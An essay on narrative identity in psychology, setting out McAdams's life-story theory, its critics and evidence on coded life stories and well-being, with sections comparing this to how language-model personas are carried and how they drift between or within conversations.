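# Narrative identity and the unity of a person's roles, in people and in language models

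## Social roles, life stories and model personas

Narrative identity is the story a person carries of their own life, including their past, present and expected future. The story changes as they do and gives their life some unity and purpose. The personality psychologist Dan McAdams set out the idea in his 1985 book, *Power, Intimacy, and the Life Story*. He proposed that the story holds together the many roles a person plays and links who they are with who they used to be. In *Narrative Identity and the Redemptive Self*, McAdams (2022) counts hundreds of hypothesis-testing studies of the idea over two decades.

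Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, speak as a character and sometimes slip out of character. Some developers now let models keep written notes about their own past. Whether these notes could serve a model as a life story serves a person depends on what a life story does, so the human case has to come first.

### Role identities and their ranking

Most adults have several roles in a day, such as father at breakfast, nurse at work and friend on the phone. A role identity is how a person sees themselves in one of these roles. Stets and Serpe's *Identity Theory*, a handbook chapter on the sociology of identity, distinguishes role identities from group identities, such as belonging to a church or a book club, and from person identities, such as being artistic. It describes a woman who thinks of herself as efficient at work (a role identity), reliable in the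 parent-teacher association (a group identity) and principled in her morals (a person identity).

Someone has an identity only if other people place them in a position and they accept the placement, according to an encyclopedia entry also called *Identity Theory*. A woman can work as a nurse for years without coming to think of herself as a nurse, in which case she has the role without the identity.

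The sociologist Sheldon Stryker asked how people choose among their role identities. For example, why does one parent spend a free weekend afternoon taking the children to the zoo while another plays golf with friends? He proposed that a person's role identities form a ranking, the salience hierarchy. An identity's salience is the probability that the person will invoke it across a variety of situations. Stets and Serpe give the example of a man who mentions that he has just become a grandfather during a talk at a professional meeting, though the talk has nothing to do with families. His grandparent identity ranks high, since he invokes it in a situation that doesn't call for it. A highly salient identity is not necessarily the one the person would call most important. Stryker and Richard Serpe found in 1994 that measures of salience and importance are related and that each contributes to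 predicting what people do.

In this theory, an identity ranks near the top when a person is strongly committed to it. Commitment is greater when giving up the role would lose the person more relationships, or ones they feel more deeply about. A man whose friendships and family ties depend on his golf club, for example, is strongly committed to being a golfer. Serpe and Stryker tested part of this theory on students who had just moved to a residential college, questioning them three times. The salience of the students' identities stayed fairly steady. Students with a highly salient identity joined organisations where they could keep acting it out, and when that did not work, the salience fell.

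The theory is meant to cover only situations where people have a real choice, which excludes most of a prisoner's day. More importantly for narrative identity, a ranking can predict what somebody does on Saturday, but it doesn't explain what makes the golfer and the parent one person, or what connects either of them to the student of twenty years earlier.

### Erikson's problem

The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson worked on roughly these questions. In *Identity, Psychosocial* (1968), he wrote that personal identity includes "a subjective sense of continuous existence and a coherent memory". He did not think that roles alone could supply this. Someone who can swap one role for another still lacks an identity in his sense. The roles have to fit into an order that lets the person grow and that has a place in the society around them. Erikson also called this order hierarchical, but he meant an arrangement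 of roles that supports a life, whereas Stryker's hierarchy is a set of probabilities.

The problem becomes pressing at the end of adolescence. A young person then has to settle on work, a partner and beliefs, and reconcile these choices with the various people they took after as a child. Erikson called this the identity crisis, by which he meant a turning point that can go well or badly. He also drew on the work of the developmental psychologists Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget, who held that only in adolescence can people trace a sequence of events backwards in their minds and see why it had to happen, an ability close to the skill a storyteller needs.

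Erikson never defined identity. Conn (1979), in *Erikson's "Identity"*, recounts that the philosopher Stuart Hampshire's approval of this choice reassured Erikson. But Conn also quotes a passage in which Erikson wrote that the conscious feeling of having an identity rests on perceiving "the selfsameness and continuity of one's existence in time and space" and on perceiving that other people recognise it.

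A person's identity can be unified across space and over time. *Unity across roles*, the spatial kind, means that someone who is a nurse, a father and a friend this year is in some way one person in all three roles. *Continuity over time* means that he is the same person who left school, however much he has changed since. The feeling of this continuity is called self-continuity. Either kind of unity can exist without the other. A woman may be much the same at work and at home yet feel cut off from who she was before she emigrated. Another may behave very differently in each of her roles and still have felt like herself since she was six.

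*A Review and Integration of Three Key Components of Identity Development*, which reviews quantitative studies of adolescents and young adults, traces the same division to Erikson. It calls unity across roles "coherence" and defines it as seeing oneself as similar in different parts of life. A coherent adolescent, for example, would feel outgoing and optimistic both at school and on the football pitch. Researchers who study life stories use "coherence" to mean how well the parts of a told story fit together, so "unity across roles" is the less ambiguous term.

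The review concludes that there is no convincing evidence that unity of that kind does people any good. Researchers have measured it by asking people to rate their traits separately in each role and computing how much the ratings overlap. A 2013 meta-analysis by Bleidorn and Ködding, which included studies of this kind, linked more overlap to higher well-being and self-esteem and to less depression and anxiety. But Baird, Le and Lucas had shown in 2006 that the usual index is also affected by things unrelated to overlap, such as a person's average trait scores. With a corrected index, the links to self-esteem and life satisfaction tend to vanish, and the link to negative feeling shrinks to little or nothing. Even the corrected index may partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

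This counts less against Erikson than it seems to, because the index measures how similar a person is across roles, and Erikson called for the roles to be integrated. A judge can be stern in court and silly with her grandchildren without the two conflicting. The review similarly suggests that inconsistency may only hurt when it produces an actual conflict, as for a teenager who hides a same-sex partner at school. So if something unites a person's roles and helps the person by doing so, it probably relates the roles to each other while letting them differ.

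McAdams thought that a story could unify a person's roles. In the summer of 1982, he and his graduate students in Chicago read Erikson and tried to describe what an identity would look like if one could see it. They considered and rejected a house with many floors, a circus with three rings and a winding path in the forest. Over the following months he settled on a story, though he admitted that Erikson never said so. A story can have a main character who acts differently in different scenes, and it can show how the character in the first chapter became the character in the last.

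### Actor, agent and author

McAdams treats the life story as a third layer of personality, built on two earlier ones, and Noba's textbook chapter *Self and Identity* describes when each develops. The first layer, the *social actor*, consists of traits and roles, and role identities belong to it. It starts to form at about eighteen months. By their second birthday most toddlers recognise themselves in a mirror, and pride and embarrassment appear at around the same age. The second layer, the *motivated agent*, consists of goals and values. Children understand by about four that desires drive what people do, and in the early school years they begin to plan and to see themselves as pursuing goals. The third layer, the *autobiographical author*, develops in adolescence and early adulthood and explains how the actor and the agent came to be as they are. The chapter gives the example of a sixteen-year-old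 whose parents divorced when she was five. She remembers cheering up her mother and notices that her friends now bring her their troubles with boyfriends. She traces her knack for advice to those early years and would like to become a marriage counsellor. A five-year-old can tell a good story about a birthday party, but the ability to connect a whole life in this way, called autobiographical reasoning, takes about another ten years to develop.

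### What a language model carries from one conversation to the next

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It can play almost any character by predicting what that character would say. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers then train the model further to play one character, the helpful AI assistant. The character a model speaks and acts as is its persona, and the assistant is its default persona.

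That default is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Once the developer releases the model, the weights stay fixed until someone trains it again, so talking to the model does not change them.

Everything else reaches the model as text, through an input window of limited size. For each new reply, the surrounding software supplies the conversation so far, which it has to cut or summarise if it outgrows the window. The system prompt comes before the conversation and contains the developer's standing instructions, which models are trained to rank above ordinary messages. A developer who wants a persona other than the default usually describes it there. The software has to send the system prompt again with every call, even though it can look like a lasting property of the model.

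A memory store adds another source of text, notes kept outside the model that the software or the model itself puts back into the input later. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), each agent (a model that runs in a loop and can use tools) had a folder that persisted across sessions, with one file for episodic memory and another for semantic memory, psychologists' terms for remembered events and general knowledge. In the main runs the agents also had a persona file, called SOUL.md. The researchers reran five agents for thirty hours without that file and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities the agents took up. The sample was small, and an agent's activities are only part of its persona, but the result is a reason not to assume that a written character explains whatever an agent does.

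Without a memory store, a model starts a new conversation with the same default character as before and no record of having had it. It keeps much of the sameness Erikson describes but lacks his "coherent memory." Models also differ from people in a way that the two parts of Erikson's account do not cover. A person's roles share one memory, so a father who works as a nurse remembers at work what he did at breakfast. A popular model may hold thousands of conversations at once, and unless a memory store connects them, they share only the weights and whatever instructions the developer sends to all of them.

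### Three kinds of persona drift

Persona drift is a change in a model's behaviour away from the persona that its developers trained into it or that somebody assigned to it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines it as a progressive divergence from an assigned role, while *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) defines it as a gradual move away from the personality that the model's provider specified. Both definitions require the change to be gradual, but people also use the term for changes that are not.

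They mean drift *within one conversation*, where the weights and system prompt stay the same and only the conversation grows. Li and colleagues, whose 2024 experiment both papers cite, found significant drift within eight rounds in a model that is now old. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift in long coding sessions with much newer models, and finds that summarising the earlier conversation does not reliably undo it. Lu and colleagues ran simulated conversations with three open models and found that coding and writing tasks kept the models close to the assistant persona, while therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI drew them away from it.

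*Reversion on resuming a conversation* is a sudden loss of persona rather than a gradual one. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated an always-on agent called Paul, which ran on the model Claude Opus 4.5. When Paul's user sent an ordinary greeting, the agent replied as though Paul were someone else. The cause was the software around the model, which sent Paul's persona as part of the system prompt when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. In a two-turn test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, and the missing part was exactly the text the software had added, including the persona. The message history was intact, so the model still had a record of having been Paul but no longer had the instruction to be Paul. When Fraile Navarro recreated these conditions, with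 automated check-in messages before the greeting, 37 of 40 sessions showed some failure of this kind, compared with none of 20 in which the software sent the persona every time.

*Variation between separate conversations* can occur without the persona slipping. Two conversations that start from the same weights and system prompt can still diverge, partly because models usually choose their words with an element of chance and partly because users say different things. Fraile Navarro, for example, found that after the persona had failed, the same objection from the user brought back ordinary persona behaviour in 13 of 37 sessions. That experiment tested recovery, so it is weak evidence of how much a persona varies between conversations in normal use.

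Anyone who blames drift on the lack of a life story has to say which kind of drift they mean. Within a short conversation, the model can see everything said so far, so missing memories cannot be the cause. In Paul's case, the software had dropped an instruction. Separate conversations come closest to a life without a story, because each begins with no past unless a memory store supplies one.

It remains unclear whether a life story unifies a person, or whether relationships, habits and temperament do that and the story describes the result. It is also unclear whether a model would gain anything from having such a story that it would not get from plain instructions sent again each time, and the answer depends on the first question.

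## How a life story is supposed to unite a person's roles

Owen, an invented example, is forty-one. He was an infantry soldier in his twenties, now works as a nurse in an emergency department and has an eleven-year-old daughter. He is calm, dislikes parties and wants to run his own ward. A list of such facts could go on for pages without explaining how being a soldier relates to being a nurse, or how either relates to being a father.

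McAdams (1995), in *What Do We Know When We Know a Person?*, argued that a list of this kind is not an identity. His eight-year-old daughter Amanda had such a list: she was shy and warm, skated well, loved amusement parks and lived in a white house. He thought that was enough for her, because children rarely find it puzzling that they are one person. In his view, adults in modern Western societies usually do. Their societies don't tell them who to be, but still expect each of them to fit in and also be unique. He added that the problem is more pressing for some American adults than for others, and probably less pressing in many societies that put less weight on individuality.

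Owen could also tell his life as a story. His father walked out when he was nine. At nineteen he joined the army to get away from home. At twenty-four, after a roadside bomb, he pressed his hands on a friend's wound for forty minutes until a helicopter came, and the friend lived. He left the army at twenty-seven, took a warehouse job, drank, and stopped answering his friends' calls. When he was thirty his daughter arrived nine weeks early. He sat by her incubator at night, watched the nurses, and realised that he had once done something like their work. He stopped drinking and began his training the following year. The story contains the same three roles as the list, but it also connects each role to the others.

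### The parts of a life story

Owen's story has most of the parts in the model McAdams proposed in 1985. McAdams pictured an inner story built like a Victorian novel, with chapters and a few key scenes. He called these scenes nuclear episodes, and they are the high points, low points and turning points of the life. Owen's would be the forty minutes after the bomb, the months of unanswered calls and the nights by the incubator.

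A life story also has an ideological setting, meaning the teller's beliefs about what matters and how the world should work. Owen believes that decent people don't leave. Without that belief, his silence towards his friends would be a dull stretch of his life rather than its low point.

The themes of agency and communion run through the scenes in varying strength. In *Narrative Identity*, McAdams and McLean (2013) define agency as the degree to which the main character can change his own life or influence others, for example through achievement or self-mastery, and communion as the degree to which he experiences connection, as in love or friendship. Owen shows agency when he gives up drinking and communion when he sits with his daughter. The scene with his wounded friend shows a lot of both.

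A life story also extends into the future. McAdams called its expected ending a generativity script, after Erikson's word for an adult's concern for the next generation. Ideally, the person leaves behind something that lasts, such as children or a body of work. Owen hopes to train young nurses, including a few who have left the army.

In McAdams's model, a life story unites a person's roles through its characters and its plot, each in a different way.

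### Imagoes: several roles in one character

The teller is the main character of a life story and appears in it in several guises, which McAdams called imagoes. He borrowed the idea from the object-relations theorists, psychoanalysts interested in people's mental images of others. His examples from his own life are the professor, the father and the streetwise guy from Gary, Indiana.

Imagoes like these follow roles closely. If every role had its own imago, the story would have as many characters as the list had roles. An imago brings roles together when it covers several of them. Owen might call one of his characters "the one who stays". This character held on to his friend, sits with frightened patients at four in the morning and has never missed one of his daughter's hospital appointments. Another, "the one who goes", enlisted to get out of the house and later let the phone ring. Owen still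 notices this second character in himself when he volunteers for extra shifts during a bad week at home.

A life story can unite roles that stay very different. Owen barks orders in the resuscitation room and loses cheerfully at board games with his daughter. His traits in the two roles would overlap little on a questionnaire, yet he recognises the same man in both. McAdams writes that imagoes also conflict, and that their conflicts often move the plot forward. Much of Owen's story is about which of his two characters will win.

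It is less clear how to establish which imagoes a person has. In 1985 McAdams proposed twelve types, derived by crossing agency with communion and drawing on Greek myths, but he now calls that scheme a bit too clever, and too formulaic for real lives. Casual observation doesn't get far either. In his 1995 paper he describes a dinner guest, Lynn, an elegant and well-travelled writer who slipped into a street-smart Chicago dialect late in the evening, by which time she had filled her wine glass about twice as often as he had. He wondered whether he was hearing a second imago, but admitted that he didn't know her well enough to say what her story was.

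*The Dialogical Self* (1992), by the Dutch psychologist Hubert Hermans with Harry Kempen and Rens van Loon, suggests a deeper objection. It describes the self as a set of positions, each with its own voice, and a person moves among them as the situation changes. It draws on the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, who read Dostoevsky's novels as arguments among characters whom no author overrules. On this view, nobody arranges Owen's imagoes from above. Whichever voice is speaking tells the whole life from its own position. As a soldier, Owen might describe nursing as the quiet job of a man who lost his nerve. As a father, he might say that nothing before the incubator counted for much. The story about staying would then be only the nurse's version, and it might seem to unify his life because the other versions aren't being told.

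Hermans disputed the idea that a life story has a single author, but he did not object to stories as such. McAdams's 1995 paper cites a book by Hermans and Kempen among the works that hold that a unified account of a life has to be a story. McAdams has since partly conceded the point about the single author. In 2022 he accepted that people have several stories in mind, often discordant ones, which they fit to the occasion. He suggested that narrative identity may be less like a novel than like "an anthology of the self", a set of short stories with recurring themes and characters. He also admitted that he had tended to gloss over the contradictions.

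An anthology can still unite roles to some degree. Owen's three versions disagree about the same bomb, warehouse and incubator, so they are at least versions of one life. But in that case the memories they share partly unite his roles, and the story contributes less than McAdams first claimed.

### Plot: how one role led to another

Owen can see what his roles have in common through an imago, but he needs the plot to explain how he got from one to the next. Nursing is just a change of career on the list, but in the story the bomb and the incubator together lead him to it, and he would probably not have become a nurse without both.

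Habermas and Reese (2015), in *Getting a life takes time*, call the links in such a plot autobiographical arguments, and making them autobiographical reasoning. An autobiographical argument connects an experience to a distant part of the teller's life, or to the person the teller has become. Dorian, a young man in their collection of interviews, used one to explain why he wanted to be a carpenter. As an early adolescent he had spent four years with his parents in the Amazon region, the happiest time of his life. He felt he owed the people there for their hospitality and wanted to go back, and a carpenter would be useful to them.

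People rarely tell their whole life story. More often they make a single autobiographical argument, as when someone searches their past for the reason they have trouble with a parent. Habermas and Reese suppose that both draw on a lasting representation in memory, the life story schema. They class this schema as a hypothetical construct, and only the stories and arguments themselves can be observed.

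Tilmann Habermas and Susan Bluck proposed in 2000 that a whole life narrative can hang together in four ways.

| Kind of coherence | What it requires | In Owen's story |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The listener can place each event in the life | The army comes before the warehouse, and his daughter's birth before his training |
| Biographical | The life fits what the culture expects a life to contain, and when | He left home, worked, had a child and settled on a career, though later than most |
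| Causal-motivational | The teller explains why he changed and acted as he did | The nights by the incubator brought back the bomb and led him into nursing |
| Thematic | The same themes run through very different events | Staying with people, and leaving them |

A good CV has the first two kinds of coherence, but it doesn't unify a life. The other two correspond roughly to the plot and the imagoes. Thematic coherence stresses what has stayed constant. Habermas and Reese's most extreme case is Robert, aged seventy-three, who explained his entire life by his rebellion against the Nazi ideology that his parents had tried to instil in him. Causal-motivational coherence makes a change plausible, and so gives a person continuity even though they have changed. Owen doesn't have to claim that he was always a nurse at heart, because he can explain how he became one.

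Biographical coherence comes largely from outside the person. McAdams learned this around 2000, when a woman in a Dutch audience told him that his interviewees' stories of suffering turned to good sounded "so American". He later decided she was probably right. He now thinks that a culture's favourite plots can displace others that would suit people with less conventional lives better. Owen's story, in which a man hits bottom and recovers through fatherhood and useful work, follows one of those favourite plots. This may be partly why it feels true to him.

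Researchers also use "coherence" for how well someone tells the story of a single event, such as last weekend, which is a separate skill. Bohn and Berntsen, as reported by Habermas and Reese, compared the two kinds of coherence between the ages of nine and fifteen. Coherence rose only moderately in single-event stories but steeply in life stories, and the two were uncorrelated after controlling for age. Habermas and Reese warn that the usual rating scales measure almost only the coherence of single events. Someone could therefore score well on them without having connected any of their roles.

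### People who see no story in their lives

In *Against Narrativity* (2004), the philosopher Galen Strawson denies that people need a story of any kind. He distinguishes the psychological claim that people normally experience their lives as a story or a collection of stories from the ethical claim that a good life requires them to. He thinks both are false, and that the ethical claim needlessly distresses people it doesn't fit.

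Strawson's argument starts from a difference in how people experience time. He calls people Diachronic if they naturally feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the future, and Episodic if they don't. He considers himself Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush towards him, and he knows that this happened to the human being he is, but he has no sense that it happened to the self who is now remembering it. He has no interest in what he has made of his life, and cares only about how he is now.

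He denies that this makes him shallow or cuts him off from his past. He thinks a person's past shapes their character the way years of practice shape a musician's playing, without needing to be remembered. Owen might be steady with patients because of what he did at twenty-four, even if he never thinks about it.

Another of Strawson's distinctions is a bigger problem for McAdams. Someone can be Diachronic, meaning they have a strong sense of having been there all along, without finding any pattern in their life. To have a life story in the relevant sense, a person must also tend to look for form in their life. If Strawson is right about Diachronic people who find no such pattern, self-continuity doesn't depend on having a story.

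Strawson's evidence is his own experience, his impressions of friends and family, and writers such as Montaigne and Virginia Woolf, whom he classifies from their work. This is enough to challenge a claim about everybody, since one person who lives well without a story would refute it, but it doesn't show how common such people are. Strawson thinks that champions of narrative are generalising from their own case, and he argues against them that there is more than one good way to live. He also says he is convinced that the best lives almost never involve telling oneself this kind of story. His evidence is too thin to support that, and he may be generalising from his own case too.

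McAdams could reply that Strawson has a life story without noticing it. McAdams's 1995 paper allows for stories "whose existence as integrative stories of the self is only vaguely discerned" by the people who made them. But then hardly anything a person said about himself could count against the theory. It is more reasonable to give up the claim that everyone needs a story. Hyvärinen, in *'Against Narrativity' Reconsidered*, agrees that many claims about narrative and the self are overstated, and says he has no trouble identifying with the Episodic person. Lukić (2024) argues against Strawson, but concludes that Strawson's view does limit the narrative account of identity, though it fails to provide a valid alternative. With that limit, McAdams's theory describes the way many people connect their roles, and leaves room for people who don't connect them or don't feel the need to.

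### What McAdams's interview could have detected

McAdams still seems to regard people without a life story as extremely rare. According to Northwestern University's *Life Isn't a Stage. It's a Story* (2026), which summarises his remarks to the *New Yorker*, he thinks nearly everyone has one, and in decades of work he has found only one exception, President Donald Trump. The strength of this evidence depends on whether his methods would have detected others.

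McAdams's main method is an interview of about two hours, and he has drawn on hundreds of them, according to Nautilus. *The Life Story Interview* (McAdams, 2007) asks people to divide their lives into two to seven chapters, as in a book, and to give each a title. Next they describe eight key scenes, including a high point, a low point and a turning point, followed by the next chapter of their lives and their hopes for the future. An adapted version, *Interviewscheme*, also asks how each chapter flows into the next, and tells people outright that they are telling a story.

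The interview therefore supplies the form that it is meant to find. A man who had never thought of his life as a book could still come up with chapters, scenes and an ending when asked, and his transcript might look much like that of someone who had thought of his life that way for twenty years. Northwestern Magazine's *So, What's Your Story?* offers readers a shortened script to try on a friend, and says that by the end they will probably find that their life "truly is a great story". McAdams knew of this problem, and wrote in 1995 that what a person tells an interviewer is only evidence of the inner story, not the story itself.

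The interview can reveal when a person fails to make connections even when asked for them. McAdams (2021), in *The Episodic Man*, describes a study by Turner and colleagues of more than 150 middle-aged adults, most of whom were in a better mood after the interview than before it. The researchers compared the ten whose mood had most clearly failed to improve with the ten whose mood had improved the most. The biggest difference was in autobiographical reasoning, which the first group rarely used. When the interviewer asked them what an event meant for their life story, they tended to get frustrated and say that it meant nothing or that they didn't know. Others said, for example, that it showed they enjoyed parties.

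McAdams took this as a sign that a small minority of people may see their lives episodically. That is hard to reconcile with a count of one outlier, unless an outlier must have no story at all. We also can't tell from the study how large the minority is. The researchers chose the ten people for their mood, so they could have missed people who enjoyed the interview but still made no connections.

McAdams based his case for the one outlier, Trump, on biographies, journalism and Trump's own words rather than an interview study. Writers who spent long periods with Trump couldn't get him to reflect on his past. When he does recount a childhood memory, such as punching his music teacher, he uses it to show that he has always been a fighter, not to explain how he became one. McAdams considered whether the sources were inadequate and decided they weren't, because there are so many. But most of them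 record what a public man was willing to say to others, and by the distinction McAdams drew in 1995, that leaves open whether Trump has an inner story. The comparison is also uneven, because McAdams's interviewees had two hours of prompting to produce a story and he reports no such session with Trump.

We shouldn't judge what Episodic people are like from McAdams's portrait of Trump either. McAdams connects Trump's lack of a story to his disregard for consistency and truth, but Strawson maintains that Episodic people are as capable of friendship and loyalty as anyone else. McAdams also describes Trump as highly narcissistic, and one case isn't enough to separate the effects of narcissism from those of living without a story.

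A questionnaire avoids some of these problems. McAdams describes one, the Awareness of Narrative Identity Questionnaire, which asks people how far they agree with statements such as that the events of their lives are meaningfully tied together. People who scored high tended to describe turning points that outside raters judged especially coherent. But a low score shows only that a person isn't aware of having a story. Listening to what people say about their past when nobody has asked for a story would reveal more, as would interviewing them again years later to see whether they make the same connections.

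### Whether the story creates the unity or reports it

Even a person who has a life story may owe their unity to something else. Suppose Owen was a calm, stubborn child. The same temperament would have kept his hands on the wound, and would now keep him steady in the emergency department and patient with his daughter. McAdams himself reported in 1995 that many traits are remarkably stable over long periods, and that in twin studies genes accounted for as much as 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people's trait scores. Owen also has the same friend as at twenty-four, and a daughter who expects him home. On this view, he was one person all along for reasons unrelated to narrative, and the story about staying is how he describes the result.

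He may even be describing more unity than there was. Strawson points out that someone who likes to find patterns but has a poor memory can make a coherent story out of very little, without intending to deceive anyone. When John Dean testified about his conversations with President Nixon during the Watergate scandal, he was right about each person's basic position and wrong about what they had said in particular conversations. A person can tell a coherent story about an incoherent life, so McAdams was wrong to write in 2022 that the existence of life stories "proves that lives are more-or-less coherent".

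McAdams's reply, in a chapter with Erika Manczak that *Life's Stories* quotes, is that life stories do not simply reflect personality but are part of it, along with traits, goals and values. This is a definition, and one part of personality could still have no effect on the other parts. McAdams's study of President George W. Bush tries to show such an effect. Bush gave up alcohol around his fortieth birthday and came to see his life as a recovery through self-discipline. McAdams argues that Bush later projected this story onto America, and so felt certain that the Iraq War would end well. But McAdams also describes Bush as extremely extraverted, not very open to new ideas and eager to defeat an enemy of his father's. Those qualities could have made him just as certain without any story.

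The reply works better for some kinds of unity than for others. Temperament and habit may be all Owen needs to behave recognisably like himself from one role to the next. But if unity requires him to understand what soldiering has to do with nursing, his temperament can't supply that understanding, however much it shaped what he did. He or someone else has to make the connection, which is what autobiographical reasoning does.

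Owen's feeling of being the same person as the nineteen-year-old recruit is harder to explain, because it could come from either source. Habermas and Reese suggest that a person's traits and roles may be enough to sustain this feeling while they stay the same. When they change, on this account, the feeling weakens, and a story that explains the change can compensate. If that is right, Owen needed his story at thirty far more than he would in an uneventful year at forty-one. Habermas and Köber have tested the prediction on people whose lives had changed. People with amnesia offer another test, because they may keep their temperament, habits and families after losing the memories they would need to build a story.

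## What coded life stories show about roles and well-being

Psychologists who study life stories have mostly looked at whether the stories benefit the people who tell them. They score stories for certain features and check whether the scores correlate with answers to questionnaires about happiness, purpose or depression. Very few have scored whether a story connects one role to another. A story could have either effect without the other, so most of this evidence bears only indirectly on McAdams's claim that stories unify people.

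### How a story becomes a set of scores

Suppose Owen takes part in such a study. He either does McAdams's two-hour interview or writes about a few important events in a booklet, which costs the researchers less. An assistant types out exactly what he said or wrote. A coder then reads the text with a manual that defines each feature and explains what earns a high or low score.

McAdams and McLean list seven features that researchers often code. Two are agency and communion, and a third is redemption, in which a bad event leads to a good outcome. A coder would find redemption in Owen's account of his daughter's early birth, since he came out of those weeks sober and about to train as a nurse. In contamination, the opposite of redemption, a good event turns bad, as when someone is thrilled by a promotion and then learns that a friend lost his job because of it. Researchers score meaning making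 by degree. Owen would score low if he only described the incubator, in the middle if he had learned something concrete, such as to return his friends' calls, and high if those nights had given him an insight into life in general. The last two features are how deeply the teller explores himself and whether he resolves the story's tensions with a positive ending.

Researchers score coherence with separate manuals. One that Elaine Reese and colleagues published in 2011 gives a story up to three points each for context (when and where the event happened), chronology (whether the order of events is clear) and theme (whether the teller introduces a topic, develops it and resolves it). Owen could score very well on this scale by telling the story of the roadside bomb clearly, even if he never mentioned that he is now a nurse.

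Scoring takes judgement, so two coders usually score some of the same stories independently. In *Functions of Autobiographical Memory in Single and Recurring Events* (Waters, 2013), two coders scored 60 stories with Reese's manual. Their agreement was .89 for theme, .98 for context and .95 for chronology, where 1 is perfect, and they then divided the remaining stories between them. Such agreement shows that the coders applied the manual in the same way, but not that the manual measures anything important about the teller.

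Finally, the researchers correlate the scores with the questionnaire results. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of .30 accounts for 9 per cent of the variation.

### Three dimensions

By 2020, researchers had coded so many features of life stories that it was hard to say which ones overlapped. McLean, Syed and colleagues (2020), in *The empirical structure of narrative identity*, pooled 2,565 stories from three large samples of young and middle-aged adults, 855 people in all, and found three groups of features that rise and fall together. The first, motivational and affective themes, covers what the main character wants and how good or bad the story feels. The second is autobiographical reasoning, and the third is structure, meaning how well the teller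 orders the story and sets the scene.

The themes were the dimension most reliably related to well-being. This fits poorly with the idea that stories help people by unifying their lives, because autobiographical reasoning is the dimension closest to doing that. Owen uses it to connect the bomb to the hospital. A story could be full of achievement and friendship without explaining how any part of the life led to another.

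Autobiographical reasoning may even reduce some people's well-being. McAdams and McLean describe studies in which young adolescent boys who made more meaning of their experiences tended to have lower well-being than boys who made less. By late adolescence, the relation could turn positive. They suggest that some boys reach adolescence with little practice in thinking about their feelings, and so find it harder to make meaning of their experiences.

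### Do stories add anything to traits?

A cheerful person may tell cheerful stories and also report higher well-being on a questionnaire. The story would then predict well-being only because both reflect the person's temperament. Researchers therefore test whether stories have incremental validity, meaning that they still predict well-being after controlling for personality traits.

Jonathan Adler and three colleagues reviewed this evidence in 2016. They divided the features of stories into motivational themes, affective themes, themes of integrative meaning and structural elements, and concluded that stories do add to the prediction of well-being. The evidence was weakest for structural elements, which include coherence. The review found more support for integrative meaning than McLean and colleagues later did, but motivational and affective themes mattered in both. Adler worked on both,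 so they aren't wholly independent.

*Narrative Identity, Traits, and Trajectories of Depression and Well-Being* adds more recent evidence from a nine-year study of 157 adults, aged about 56 on average. Participants reported on their well-being and depression every year and wrote about their greatest current challenge in life. Coders scored the 1,211 accounts for agency and communion. Both themes were related to well-being and depression over the nine years, even after accounting for personality traits.

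To help predict well-being, coded stories have to add information to questionnaires on the same subject as well as to measures of traits. Blackie, Weststrate and colleagues asked 411 people to write about a very difficult experience and to fill in standard questionnaires about how they had grown from adversity. The growth that coders found in the stories matched the questionnaire answers to some extent, but it did not improve the prediction of well-being beyond what the questionnaires already provided.

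Even where a story adds something, it may partly repeat the well-being questionnaire. McAdams and McLean illustrate high agency with someone who says that since her divorce "I have accomplished virtually any goal I set for myself." A widely used well-being questionnaire asks people whether they are good at managing their daily responsibilities. Anyone who could say what she said would probably answer yes, and the correlation between agency and well-being would then partly show that people describe themselves consistently.

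It is also unclear whether redemptive stories make people happier or happy people tell redemptive stories. McAdams and McLean, who raise this question, cite a study by Tavernier and Willoughby as consistent with the first possibility. Final-year high-school students who found positive meaning in a difficult turning point had higher well-being than students who didn't, even allowing for their well-being three years earlier. So the result isn't simply due to already happier students finding more positive meaning, though something else could have improved both their lives and their stories in those three years.

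### Coherence and well-being

The belief that a coherent life story is a sign of health goes back at least to Freud, who thought that his neurotic patients couldn't give an ordered account of their lives. Waters found surprisingly little evidence for this belief and knew of only one direct test. In that 1999 study, Dana Baerger and McAdams reported that people with more coherent life stories were happier, more satisfied and less depressed. Nobody had run a similar test on the coherence of stories about single events.

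In Waters's own test, 103 undergraduates, most of them eighteen or nineteen, each wrote about two highly significant events and filled in questionnaires, which he grouped into three kinds of well-being. The coherence of their narratives correlated at .35 with having positive relationships and at .22 with a sense of purpose and of contributing to a community. Its correlation with a positive view of oneself was .19, which was not statistically significant by the usual threshold. The largest correlation accounts for about 12 per cent of the differences in well-being between students, and the smallest for about 4 per cent. Waters and his supervisor Robyn Fivush published a version of the study in 2015.

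Vanden Poel and Hermans (2019), in *Narrative Coherence and Identity*, tried to extend this result. (This is Dirk Hermans, not Hubert Hermans of the dialogical self.) They recruited 395 Americans aged 18 to 30 online and registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. Each person wrote about two events, and coders used the same manual as Waters. The correlation between coherence and overall well-being was .06, too small to distinguish from zero. Waters's highest figure had been for relationships, but on one of the questionnaires that contributed to it, Vanden Poel and Hermans found a correlation of only .07.

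People with more coherent stories did report slightly more personal growth (a correlation of .11) and slightly less anxiety (−.14), but with twelve subscales, one or two such results could easily turn up by chance. The correlation with identity problems, which included never having known what one believed or valued, is more relevant to unity. People with less coherent stories reported slightly more of these problems (−.11), which accounts for about 1 per cent of the differences between people. When the researchers analysed men and women separately, which they had not planned to do, the correlation was −.21 among men and indistinguishable from zero among women.

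The links may be stronger among people with severe identity disturbance. *Narrative Coherence of Turning Point Memories* cites several studies that link incoherent stories to borderline personality disorder, which involves such disturbance. Vanden Poel and Hermans likewise expected a clearer pattern in a clinical sample, because most healthy people tell fairly coherent stories and so don't differ much.

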